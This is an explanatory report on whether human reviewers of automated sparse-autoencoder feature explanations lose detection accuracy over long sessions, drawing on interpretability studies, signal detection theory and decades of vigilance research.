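# Vigilance decrement in human review of automated feature explanations

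## What does a person do when reviewing an automated feature explanation?

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detected targets the longer people spend on a monitoring task. Psychologists know it mainly from people who watch displays for infrequent signals. Reviewing automated feature explanations, a newer task from artificial intelligence research, may be subject to the same decline. Researchers break a language model's internal activity into a very large number of parts, called features, and have another language model write a short explanation of each one. Some explanations are wrong, and people can check only a small share of them. Nobody has published a measurement of how well reviewers sustain their attention as they work, so any prediction has to come from other tasks and is only useful to the extent that those tasks resemble this one.

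Suppose four reviewers have 100 hours between them to review a set of 1,000,000 explanations. At two minutes per explanation, they can review 3,000, or 0.3% of the set. Each reviewer makes 750 judgements of the same kind.

### Sparse autoencoders and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. Individual neurons can be hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

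A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list of activations as a sum of a few items from a much longer inventory. It is a small network with two layers. The encoder turns the activations x into a longer list f, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the offsets b, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic form, in which training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activity in f and so pushes most entries of f to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

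Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, which some papers call a "latent". The matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction, the pattern it adds to the model's activity when the feature is active. An autoencoder's dictionary is the set of all the features it has learned. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The smallest had 1,048,576 features, about as many as the four reviewers face, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One feature in the largest dictionary was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its maximum strength, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

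### How a feature gets its explanation and score

Training produces directions but doesn't name them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline to name them, which others have since adopted. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they drew 40 passages of 32 tokens, put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation. They gave these passages to a language model, the explainer, and asked it to describe the common pattern briefly.

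An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers many passages where the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't". Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the passages with the strongest activations tended to write narrow explanations, while one given passages from the whole range of activation strengths sometimes wrote very vague ones.

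The last step gives the explanation an automated score. In detection, a scoring model reads the explanation and a shuffled batch of five passages, then labels each passage as activating the feature or not. In fuzzing, the passages contain marked tokens. In some passages the marks are on tokens where the feature was active, and in others they are on the wrong tokens. The scoring model has to identify which passages are marked correctly. Both scores are the share of correct answers, so guessing scores about 0.5. In tests on one dictionary, Paulo and colleagues found median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Human-written explanations did about as well, and randomly assigned explanations scored 0.51.

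The two tests measure different things. For example, the explanation of one feature in the same dictionary describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, in a formal or descriptive tone. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scoring model could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs appear in nearly any passage.

Recent work keeps this design but changes the details. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two language models from different developers, each of which wrote explanations and tested the other's. Some of the test passages activated another feature with a similar direction, which made the test harder than using random text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits explanations to 20 words and has the scoring model sort passages into bands of activation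 strength.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees this material on one page. For example, Paulo and colleagues give two explanations for a feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9b, an open model from Google. Given only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. That explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer wrote a clumsier explanation that covers buffers and zones but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the heroine of a television series. This one scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

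A reviewer who checks the buffer explanation against only the passages that strongly activate the feature will find little wrong with it. Further down the page, the reviewer sees "Buffy" and has to consider whether the feature responds to a concept at all or mostly to a sequence of letters.

Passages that activate a feature weakly are worth reviewing, but they are harder to judge. Bricken and colleagues found that 98% of tokens were Arabic where a feature for Arabic script was strongly active, but only 25% were where it was barely active. A few weak passages that do not fit therefore do not prove that an explanation is wrong. Templeton and colleagues add that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, which is a reason to tolerate some mismatches among the weak ones. However, Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have only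 one in their top examples, and the others appear only at weaker activations. The reviewer has to decide for each feature whether a stray passage is noise or a second meaning.

The page also lists promoted tokens, which the feature makes the model more likely to output next. Researchers estimate them by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Sometimes the list is almost enough to judge the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many dictionaries, one feature has the explanation "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". Its top promoted token is "Dashboard", with a score of 2.17, and the next nine are variants of the word. Even so, the list doesn't show whether the feature responds to the word anywhere or only in code.

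Other lists of promoted tokens don't help the reviewer choose between explanations. A second Neuronpedia page gives two competing explanations of one feature. One is "numerical values and related symbols", and the other describes line numbers in the headers of files that record changes to code. The promoted tokens include "Buffalo" and the Italian word for disambiguation, which support neither explanation.

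The tokens a feature promotes can also fail to match a sound explanation. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) compared what activates a feature with what the feature does to the model's output. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable interpretations of both. A reviewer who flags every mismatch between explanation and promoted tokens would therefore flag many explanations that accurately describe the activating text.

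### The possible verdicts

The fullest account of reviewers at work comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, who built a review interface and had three interpretability researchers use it on a dictionary of 16,384 features. The interface offers five final verdicts:

- **Well-Explained:** the explanation fits the pattern across the passages.
- **Missed Syntax:** the explanation leaves out a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending.
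- **Missed Context:** the explanation leaves out a shared topic, domain or tone.
- **Noisy Activation:** the passages have no coherent pattern, so the fault lies with the autoencoder.
- **Incoherent Splitting:** two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.

A button for "Unsure" lets the reviewer put off a decision.

To study attention, these verdicts have to be reduced to two, flagging the explanation or passing it. Missed Syntax and Missed Context clearly count as flags, and so does Noisy Activation when the explanation describes a pattern that the passages lack. Incoherent Splitting doesn't fit either verdict well. In one case from *DECODE*, a feature was active on words that begin with "sta", except for "state", which had its own feature. Both explanations were accurate, and the fault appeared only when an expert read them side by side. A reviewer who sees one explanation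 at a time can't catch this fault, so it would be unfair to count it as a miss.

Studies differ considerably on how accurate an explanation must be. The human raters for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) accepted a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in, for example, all 20 of its strongest passages and throughout a random sample of others. They still expected to accept some features wrongly and reject others wrongly. Paulo and colleagues gave their human raters a four-point scale, on which a three means the explanation is present in the text but incomplete. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model as judge and instructs it to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to be wary of explanations built on words like "things" or "terms". The buffer explanation would probably fail the attention-layer raters' standard and might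 earn a three from Paulo's. An explanation is therefore wrong when it fails a stated standard, which a team has to set before work starts. Otherwise it is hard to tell a reviewer whose standard drifts in the third hour from one who has stopped reading carefully.

The experts in *DECODE* took between 0.47 and 1.08 minutes per judgement, depending on the person and the stage of the work. To check their verdicts, one of the system's authors later judged 233 of the features with help from a language model, which took about eight hours, or roughly two minutes per feature. The four imagined reviewers work at the pace of this careful second check.

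### Review as a detection task

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse such decisions, with a wrong explanation as the target. A hit is a wrong explanation that the reviewer flags, a miss is one the reviewer passes, and a false alarm is a sound explanation that the reviewer flags. One of the *DECODE* experts made what looks like a false alarm. The explanations of one feature centred on the word "missing", and the expert flagged the explanation after finding few passages that matched. On closer inspection, the expert found the pattern in paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to Well-Explained.

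The theory assumes that each explanation leaves the reviewer with some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong explanations produce more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap, since some sound explanations look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. Two numbers describe the result. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions, and so measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong explanations from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off, or how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

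d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. These formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally wide. A criterion of zero lies midway between them, and a positive one means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

Suppose a reviewer flags 84% of wrong explanations and 16% of sound ones. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is about 2 and c is about 0. The table starts with this reviewer's numbers and changes one at a time.

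| Change in the reviewer | d′ | c | Hits per 100 wrong explanations | False alarms per 100 sound ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 84 | 16 |
| Wants more evidence before flagging | 2 | 0.5 | 69 | 7 |
| Tells wrong from sound less well | 1.5 | 0 | 77 | 23 |
| Tells wrong from sound much less well | 1 | 0 | 69 | 31 |

When a reviewer grows reluctant to flag, hits and false alarms both fall, whereas when sensitivity falls and the criterion stays the same, hits fall and false alarms rise. Telling the two kinds of decline apart therefore requires counting both. A supervisor who tracked only hits would see the same fall from 84 to 69 in the second and fourth rows, although one reviewer can still tell good explanations from bad and the other is losing that ability. The criterion can also shift while the false-alarm rate stays steady. If hits drop to 60% while false alarms stay at 16%,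 d′ has fallen to about 1.25 and c has risen to about 0.37.

Both kinds of difference can occur between people as well as from one hour to the next. Kim and colleagues report that their three experts agreed moderately to substantially and differed mainly in how strictly they drew the boundary between Well-Explained and Noisy Activation. That seems to be a difference in c, but the study can't prove it, because features come without true explanations and the checking author was interpreting the same evidence as the experts.

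The same gap makes it hard to measure any decline among the four reviewers, because H and F can't be calculated until somebody knows which explanations are wrong. The team can plant seeded errors, which are known wrong explanations, among the real ones, but the d′ it then measures depends on which errors it plants. Even a tired reviewer can easily catch an explanation borrowed from an unrelated feature. The buffer explanation is much harder to catch because it fits every strong passage and fails further down the page.

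## How much is there to review, and how often are the explanations wrong?

The imagined dictionary of 1,000,000 explanations is small by the field's standards. The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features, and it covers only the model's middle layer. Many of those features are dead, meaning they stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. Nobody has to review dead features, because the explainer has no passages to describe. The share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest to 35% in the next and 65% in the largest, which still has roughly 11.7 million live features.

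Open releases tend to have narrower dictionaries but many more of them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Its widest dictionaries have 131,072 features each, which comes to 6.3 million across the 48 layers of one model. The whole suite has more than 30 million. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers three places in every layer of a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and one complete set of its wider dictionaries has about 5.5 million features. *Transcoders*, which are similar to autoencoders but predict the output of part of a layer from its input, can be similarly wide. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

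Several dictionaries may describe the same layer, so these totals probably overstate the number of distinct concepts, though they don't overstate the number of explanations. Two nearly identical features get separate explanations, and one can be wrong while the other is right.

### The hours it would take

Reviewing a million explanations at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. If each of the four reviewers spent 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, they would finish in a little over four years.

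| Set of features | Number | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| The imagined dictionary | 1,000,000 | 33,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one set of the wider dictionaries | 5.5 million | 180,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, widest dictionaries, all layers | 6.3 million | 210,000 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, live features of the largest dictionary | 11.7 million | 390,000 |

Even at the pace of the fastest *DECODE* expert, the imagined dictionary would take about 7,800 hours, far beyond the 100 available.

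Review was much slower in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), which asked 21 people to interpret two features from an autoencoder trained on an image model. For each feature, the participants looked at five images marked with activation scores and wrote down what the high-scoring areas had in common. They then predicted the scores for ten more images, each divided into 16 squares. The two features together took 25 minutes on average, even though the researchers had reduced the scale to three levels to make the task easier. The researchers discarded five participants because their explanations of both features were missing or too vague to use.

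At 12.5 minutes per feature, the four reviewers would get through 480 features in their 100 hours. But reviewers checking a ready-made explanation don't have to write one or fill in 160 squares, so the image study is a poor guide to their speed. It is a better guide to how long it takes a person to interpret a feature from scratch and test the result.

### Would reviewing neurons be less work?

Some researchers now doubt that a dictionary is needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with autoencoder features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most single neurons are understandable. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations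 as two separate "poles". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, about 90% of the poles had one main function, roughly 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

If reviewers checked neurons instead of features, the model's design would fix the number of explanations, whereas researchers can always train a wider dictionary. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Reviewing one explanation per neuron would take about 10,000 hours, or 20,000 if each pole had its own. The 3,000 reviews would cover about 1% of the neurons. Frontier models have millions of neurons, so reviewing them all would take at least tens of thousands of hours. That would be less work than reviewing the largest dictionaries, but people would still read only a small sample.

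It is less clear that each explanation would be easier to judge. Cammarata examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with AI tools and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. Reviewers of neurons would therefore face the same doubts about stray passages.

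### How few features people have rated

The number of human ratings is tiny compared with these totals. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), one of the more systematic studies, compared three types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which it introduced. The researchers trained each type at three places in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B, with three levels of sparsity for each combination, for a total of 81 autoencoders. Five raters each judged one feature from every autoencoder, in random order. The raters saw passages from the full range of activation strengths and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature mostly had a single meaning.

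The human raters produced 405 ratings. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, so the raters saw roughly one feature in 26,000. The same researchers had a language model write and test explanations for 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders, or 154,000 features in total, about 380 times the number of human ratings.

The human ratings were enough for their purpose of comparing three types of autoencoder, which came out about equally interpretable. We can't use them to estimate how often explanations are wrong. The raters judged whether a feature had a single meaning and added a short explanation of their own where they could, but a feature with one clear meaning can still have a wrong explanation. We would also learn little from the ratings about attention over a long job, since each rater judged 81 features and each imagined reviewer faces 750.

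### How often the explanations fail

The most direct estimate of the error rate comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, participants in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They checked explanations of the first 50 features in a dictionary of about 16,000 for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, had written the explanations using Delphi, EleutherAI's software for generating and scoring them. The researchers also wrote their own explanation of each feature for comparison.

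Under their strict standard, an explanation had to cover most of the feature's activations in one or two brief sentences, with clear boundaries, and hold up against edge cases and weak activations. If the feature had a clear effect on the model's output, the explanation also had to state that effect. An explanation that missed any of these requirements failed.

Nineteen of the 50 explanations failed, or 38%. If the first 50 features are as good as a random sample, a 95% interval runs from roughly 26% to 52%. The failures were of four types:

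- **Too broad or too narrow (7):** the explanation drew the feature's boundary in the wrong place.
- **Output missed (7):** the explanation described the text that activates the feature, although the feature is better understood by what it makes the model write next.
- **Factually wrong (2):** for example, Delphi described a feature as responding to "short substrings" when it responds to tokens ending in "u".
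- **Hard to read (3):** one explanation spent 89 words listing days of the week and time expressions for a feature about the timing of formal events.

The number of these explanations that the four reviewers should flag depends on the standard they use. The table applies four standards to the same 50 explanations, assuming each explanation failed only in the way the researchers recorded.

| What counts as wrong | Failures in 50 | Expected in 3,000 random reviews |
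|---|---|---|
| Any of the four types | 19 (38%) | 1,140 |
| Any type except hard to read | 16 (32%) | 960 |
| Only errors about the activating text | 9 (18%) | 540 |
| Only factual errors | 2 (4%) | 120 |

The last row is based on two cases, so its true value could be from about 1% to 13%. Even so, the choice of standard changes the expected number of targets almost tenfold. A reviewer using the strictest standard would flag more than one explanation in three, while one looking only for factual errors might go nearly an hour between errors.

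### Would people write better explanations?

Parkhamchuk and Payne's second experiment makes it hard to treat a careful person's explanation as the correct answer when judging automated ones. Interpretability researchers wrote explanations for 27 features using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and turn a feature up to see how the model's output changed. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared these explanations with Delphi's and with those of an AI agent they had built, which could run similar tests.

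| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 feature |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 features |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 features |

The researchers' explanations scored little better than guessing on detection and fuzzing. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the tests are at fault. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The human explanation listed all three and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%. For another feature, a researcher worked out that it predicts a next word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. The scoring model apparently has trouble applying an explanation with several qualifications, and a statement about the output doesn't help it sort inputs.

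The embedding column gives this reading some support. Embedding scoring uses the explanation as a search query and measures how well it retrieves passages that activate the feature. The researchers' explanations scored almost as well as the others here, which would be surprising if the researchers had simply misunderstood the features. However, all three methods scored so similarly that the test may not separate good explanations from bad ones very well. Some of the human explanations may also have been poor. One, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored about 30% on detection, well below guessing, and the evidence that it was accurate is the team's own manual testing. The experiment doesn't settle whether the people or the scores were wrong. The discussion of triage covers how closely human judgments and scores agree in general.

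The agent's results suggest that more computation would not remove the need for review either. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or $390,000 to $1.7 million for the imagined dictionary, and scored no better than Delphi on average. In several runs it found the correct explanation, kept revising and ended with a worse one. It rarely used its tool for testing a feature's effect on the output, because what it learned that way did not count toward its score. About 15% of the features the researchers looked at were output-driven, and they report that every automated method explained these features wrongly.

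Some features may have no good short explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the 27 features by how much of their total activation came from a single token. The best explanation from any method scored 91.6% on average for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most diffuse. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. If so, a reviewer may be right to reject a diffuse feature's explanation and still be unable to suggest a better one.

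### Explanations that fit every passage shown

Parkhamchuk and Payne looked for faults in explanations, but a feature can also fail to respond to the concept its explanation names, even when every passage shown to the reviewer fits. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using explanations. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activate the feature its "sensitivity". This report calls it coverage, to avoid confusion with a reviewer's sensitivity, d′.

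Coverage fell as dictionaries got wider. In Gemma Scope, Google's open suite, coverage averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million, the size the four reviewers face. The wider dictionaries missed about one similar passage in seven, roughly twice the rate of the narrower ones. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for how often features are active, and it also appeared in seven types of smaller autoencoder.

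A high automated score did not guarantee that a feature would respond to new passages. Among 1,347 features in a million-feature dictionary that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the language model had written unsuitable passages, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 that had failed to activate their features. The raters judged only one of these unrelated and 79% indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

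These figures measure coverage only among common and relatively simple features, not across the whole dictionary. The researchers left out features that were rarely active and those that often stopped responding when a passage was shortened, which excluded 79% of the features they examined at the million-feature width.

Part of the cause may be *absorption*, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some passages. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on a passage about algebra because a separate algebra feature activates instead. A reviewer who sees only passages that activate the mathematics feature won't see the algebra passage. If they approve the explanation "mathematics", they have judged the passages in front of them correctly, and reading more carefully wouldn't help. To catch the error, the team would have to add passages that fit the explanation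 but don't activate the feature.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues also noticed that when they added an automated explanation to the example passages, the language model became less likely to write text that activated the feature. From the samples, they suspected that the explanations were sometimes too general and imprecise. This is only a side observation, but it fits the failures that Parkhamchuk and Payne counted.

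### Imprecise explanations and important omissions

Most of the known failures are minor. A researcher who relies on an explanation that mentions "so far" but leaves out "to date" will probably come to no harm. It would be more serious if an explanation left out something that bears on whether the model is safe to use. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. A feature might be strongly active on customer complaints and weakly active when the model is about to mislead a user. The explanation "customer complaints" could still get good scores on the usual measures, and it might even be more accurate than the one for "so far".

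Low coverage can have the same effect. Tian and colleagues use the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it responds to only some of them, the explanation "harmful requests" may fit every passage on the review page, but a team that used the feature to detect harmful requests would miss the others.

A reviewer may be looking for imprecise explanations or for explanations that omit something important. Imprecise explanations are common. By Parkhamchuk and Payne's standard, about 380,000 explanations in the imagined dictionary would fail in some way, most of them for ordinary reasons. Nobody has measured how often an explanation omits something important. This is presumably rare, because most features have nothing to do with dangerous behaviour. Even a link to deception doesn't by itself make an omission important, because a model can know about lies without lying, as Templeton and colleagues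 point out.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the million explanations hide something important. A sample of 50 features, like the one in the SPAR study, would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including one. The four reviewers' 3,000 random reviews would include 0.3 such cases on average, so there is about a 3 in 4 chance that they would see none. They would also see more than a thousand imprecise explanations. If they used the same button to flag every problem, their flags would not distinguish a serious case from a minor correction.

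## What happens to detection during a long monitoring task?

Each of the four reviewers has 25 hours of judgements ahead. Psychologists have studied monitoring tasks since the 1940s, most of them much shorter than that. They agree that detection usually falls as the task goes on, but disagree about why. The cause matters for review because a reviewer who has become reluctant to flag explanations needs different help from one who can no longer tell good explanations from bad.

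### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, recount that Mackworth studied the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in a laboratory. Observers watched a thin line move in steps, like the hand of a clock, against a plain white background, and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. Detection dropped steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

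According to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The telephone call is the most puzzling result, because a short interruption shouldn't do much for someone who is simply worn out.

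It isn't clear how many explanations correspond to Mackworth's half hour. A reviewer judges only 15 in that time, so the decline could begin within the first few explanations if it depends on minutes worked, or take days if it depends on the number of judgements. In a word task from 2016, people judged 500 words in about 12 minutes, while a reviewer would need nearly 17 hours to judge as many explanations. The steep early drop is also an average over many people. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve, so a team couldn't use it to predict when a particular reviewer's detection will start to decline.

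### A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity?

In 1963 two pairs of researchers applied signal detection theory to the decline in detection and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion over time, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell when observers watched a continuously moving clock hand for brief pauses. It fell even when observers had to choose between alternatives, which makes the criterion irrelevant.

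Klein and Feltmate point out that observers in Broadbent and Gregory's first study didn't detect fewer targets over time, so there was no decline to explain. In 1965, Broadbent and Gregory ran another study, using a flash of light every 3.5 seconds. Observers said whether each flash was the slightly brighter target and whether they were sure. Their sensitivity (d′) again held steady.

Pace seemed to explain part of the conflict. In a later experiment with flashes, Jane Mackworth found that d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that d′ falls only if the observer must also compare each event with a remembered standard. He tested this with 45 minutes of sounds. In one version, every sound was a tone and the target was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. In the other, every sound was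 a burst of noise and the target had a tone inside it, so listeners could judge each sound on its own. Some groups heard 15 sounds a minute and others 30. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, but d′ fell only in the group that had both the fast pace and the remembered standard.

Parasuraman analyzed earlier studies and put the dividing line between slow and fast tasks at about one event every 2.5 seconds. Explanation review is far slower, and the explanation stays on the page beside the passages. By this rule, reviewers should grow reluctant to flag explanations but remain able to tell wrong ones from sound ones. However, they also have to remember the team's standard for what counts as wrong. And if the page has 40 passages, as many as Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, a reviewer who reads them all in two minutes has three seconds for each, which is close to Parasuraman's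 dividing line.

A loss of sensitivity (d′) may reduce hits less than a stricter criterion does. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further studies in 1977 and found that a stricter criterion nearly always explained at least part of the decline and often all of it. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. For a reviewer who starts with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, a 20% loss of d′ would reduce hits from 84% to 79%, whereas a rise in the criterion from 0 to 0.5 would reduce them to 69%.

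### The 1995 meta-analysis

In 1995 Judi See and colleagues analysed 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and concluded that sensitivity loss was much more common than Swets and Parasuraman had thought. For each condition they subtracted sensitivity in the last period from sensitivity in the first and divided the difference by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed a loss.

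See's team separated sensory tasks, in which the target is a physical change such as a brighter light, from tasks that use letters, digits or other symbols. The symbolic tasks are closer to reading explanations. The table shows the average loss of sensitivity in each group, using the figures Klein and Feltmate reproduce. The groups add up to 136 conditions, two fewer than the total.

| What the observer compares | Pace | Symbolic tasks: effect (conditions) | Sensory tasks: effect (conditions) |
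|---|---|---|---|
| Things shown together | Slow | 0.00 (1) | 0.91 (7) |
| Things shown together | Fast | 0.47 (30) | 0.74 (30) |
| Each item with a remembered standard | Slow | 0.78 (3) | 0.38 (15) |
| Each item with a remembered standard | Fast | 0.76 (5) | 0.72 (45) |

Only one symbolic group is large, and its tasks were fast. The two slow groups, which most resemble review, contain only four conditions in total. The one condition that didn't require remembering a standard showed no loss, and the three that did showed a loss slightly above the overall average. Either result could apply to review, because reviewers compare the explanation both with the passages in front of them and with a standard they remember. Four conditions are far too few to tell whether review would show no loss or a substantial one.

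The symbolic tasks also differ a good deal from reading. In one, every item was a blurry digit and the target was zero. People might get worse at that task because they see the digits less well, even if their understanding doesn't change. We also can't convert an effect of 0.47 into a number of missed explanations, because it is scaled by the variation in each experiment.

### The dispute over the word task

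Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity might not be real. Observers in vigilance experiments make almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion can't reduce them much further. Hits fall while false alarms appear to stay the same, and the calculated d′ drops as a result.

Suppose a block of trials contains 90 ordinary items and the observer's true d′ is 4. With a criterion of 1, the observer finds 84% of the targets and probably makes no false alarms. If the criterion rises to 1.5, the observer finds only 69%, still probably with no false alarms. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers commonly substitute half a false alarm. Measured d′ then falls from about 3.5 to 3.0, although true d′ hasn't changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, agree that a loss of sensitivity can't be distinguished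 from a rise in criterion when false alarms start out this rare.

Thomson's team designed a word task to produce more false alarms. People watched single words appear and responded to any that named a four-legged creature, such as "cougar" or "llama". In the standard version, each block of 100 words had 10 targets and 90 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "phone". In the other version, lures replaced 10 of the unrelated words. The lures named creatures without four legs, such as "canary" and "lobster". Detection fell in both versions. Sensitivity also seemed to fall when the researchers counted all responses. When they compared only targets with lures, they found no loss of sensitivity, but the criterion still became stricter.

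Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, objected to both the experiment and the conclusion. Lures create three kinds of word, so people may use two criteria, one between unrelated words and lures and another between lures and targets. There are also three sensitivities to measure, and Thomson's team based its conclusion on one. Participants worked online, with no control over where they were or who was with them. Fraulini and colleagues added that a shortage of false alarms distorts the measured criterion as well as d′, so the shortage is no reason to trust the criterion and dismiss d′. That is a fair reply about the older experiments, but it is weaker against the comparison with lures, because Thomson's team introduced lures to raise the false-alarm rate.

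The same five critics then ran the task in a laboratory with 130 students (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018, *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*). They reported that detections and false alarms fell and the criterion became stricter. Sensitivity rose, whether they measured it over all words or against lures alone, though they still had doubts about the lure analysis. In the version with lures, detection dropped sharply until the third of five blocks and then partly recovered.

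Some sound explanations look faulty at first, which makes them natural lures for reviewers. In *DECODE*, for example, an expert flagged the feature for "missing" but passed it after a closer look. A team that wants to know which kind of decline its reviewers show needs enough of these lures, because reviewers will rarely flag plainly good explanations by mistake.

### When the reviewer stops paying attention

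Brief lapses of attention change the calculated d′ and criterion, even though neither measure describes such lapses. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion stops taking in the page one time in ten and passes whatever is on it, but reviews the other pages as well as before. Hits fall from 84% to 76% and false alarms from 16% to 14%. The formulas then give a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.2, as if the reviewer had become both less able and more cautious.

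Researchers can separate lapses from the other causes by using targets of different strengths and plotting how often people respond at each strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. According to *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, a change of criterion moves the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top. Lapses have this effect because someone who isn't paying attention misses even the obvious targets.

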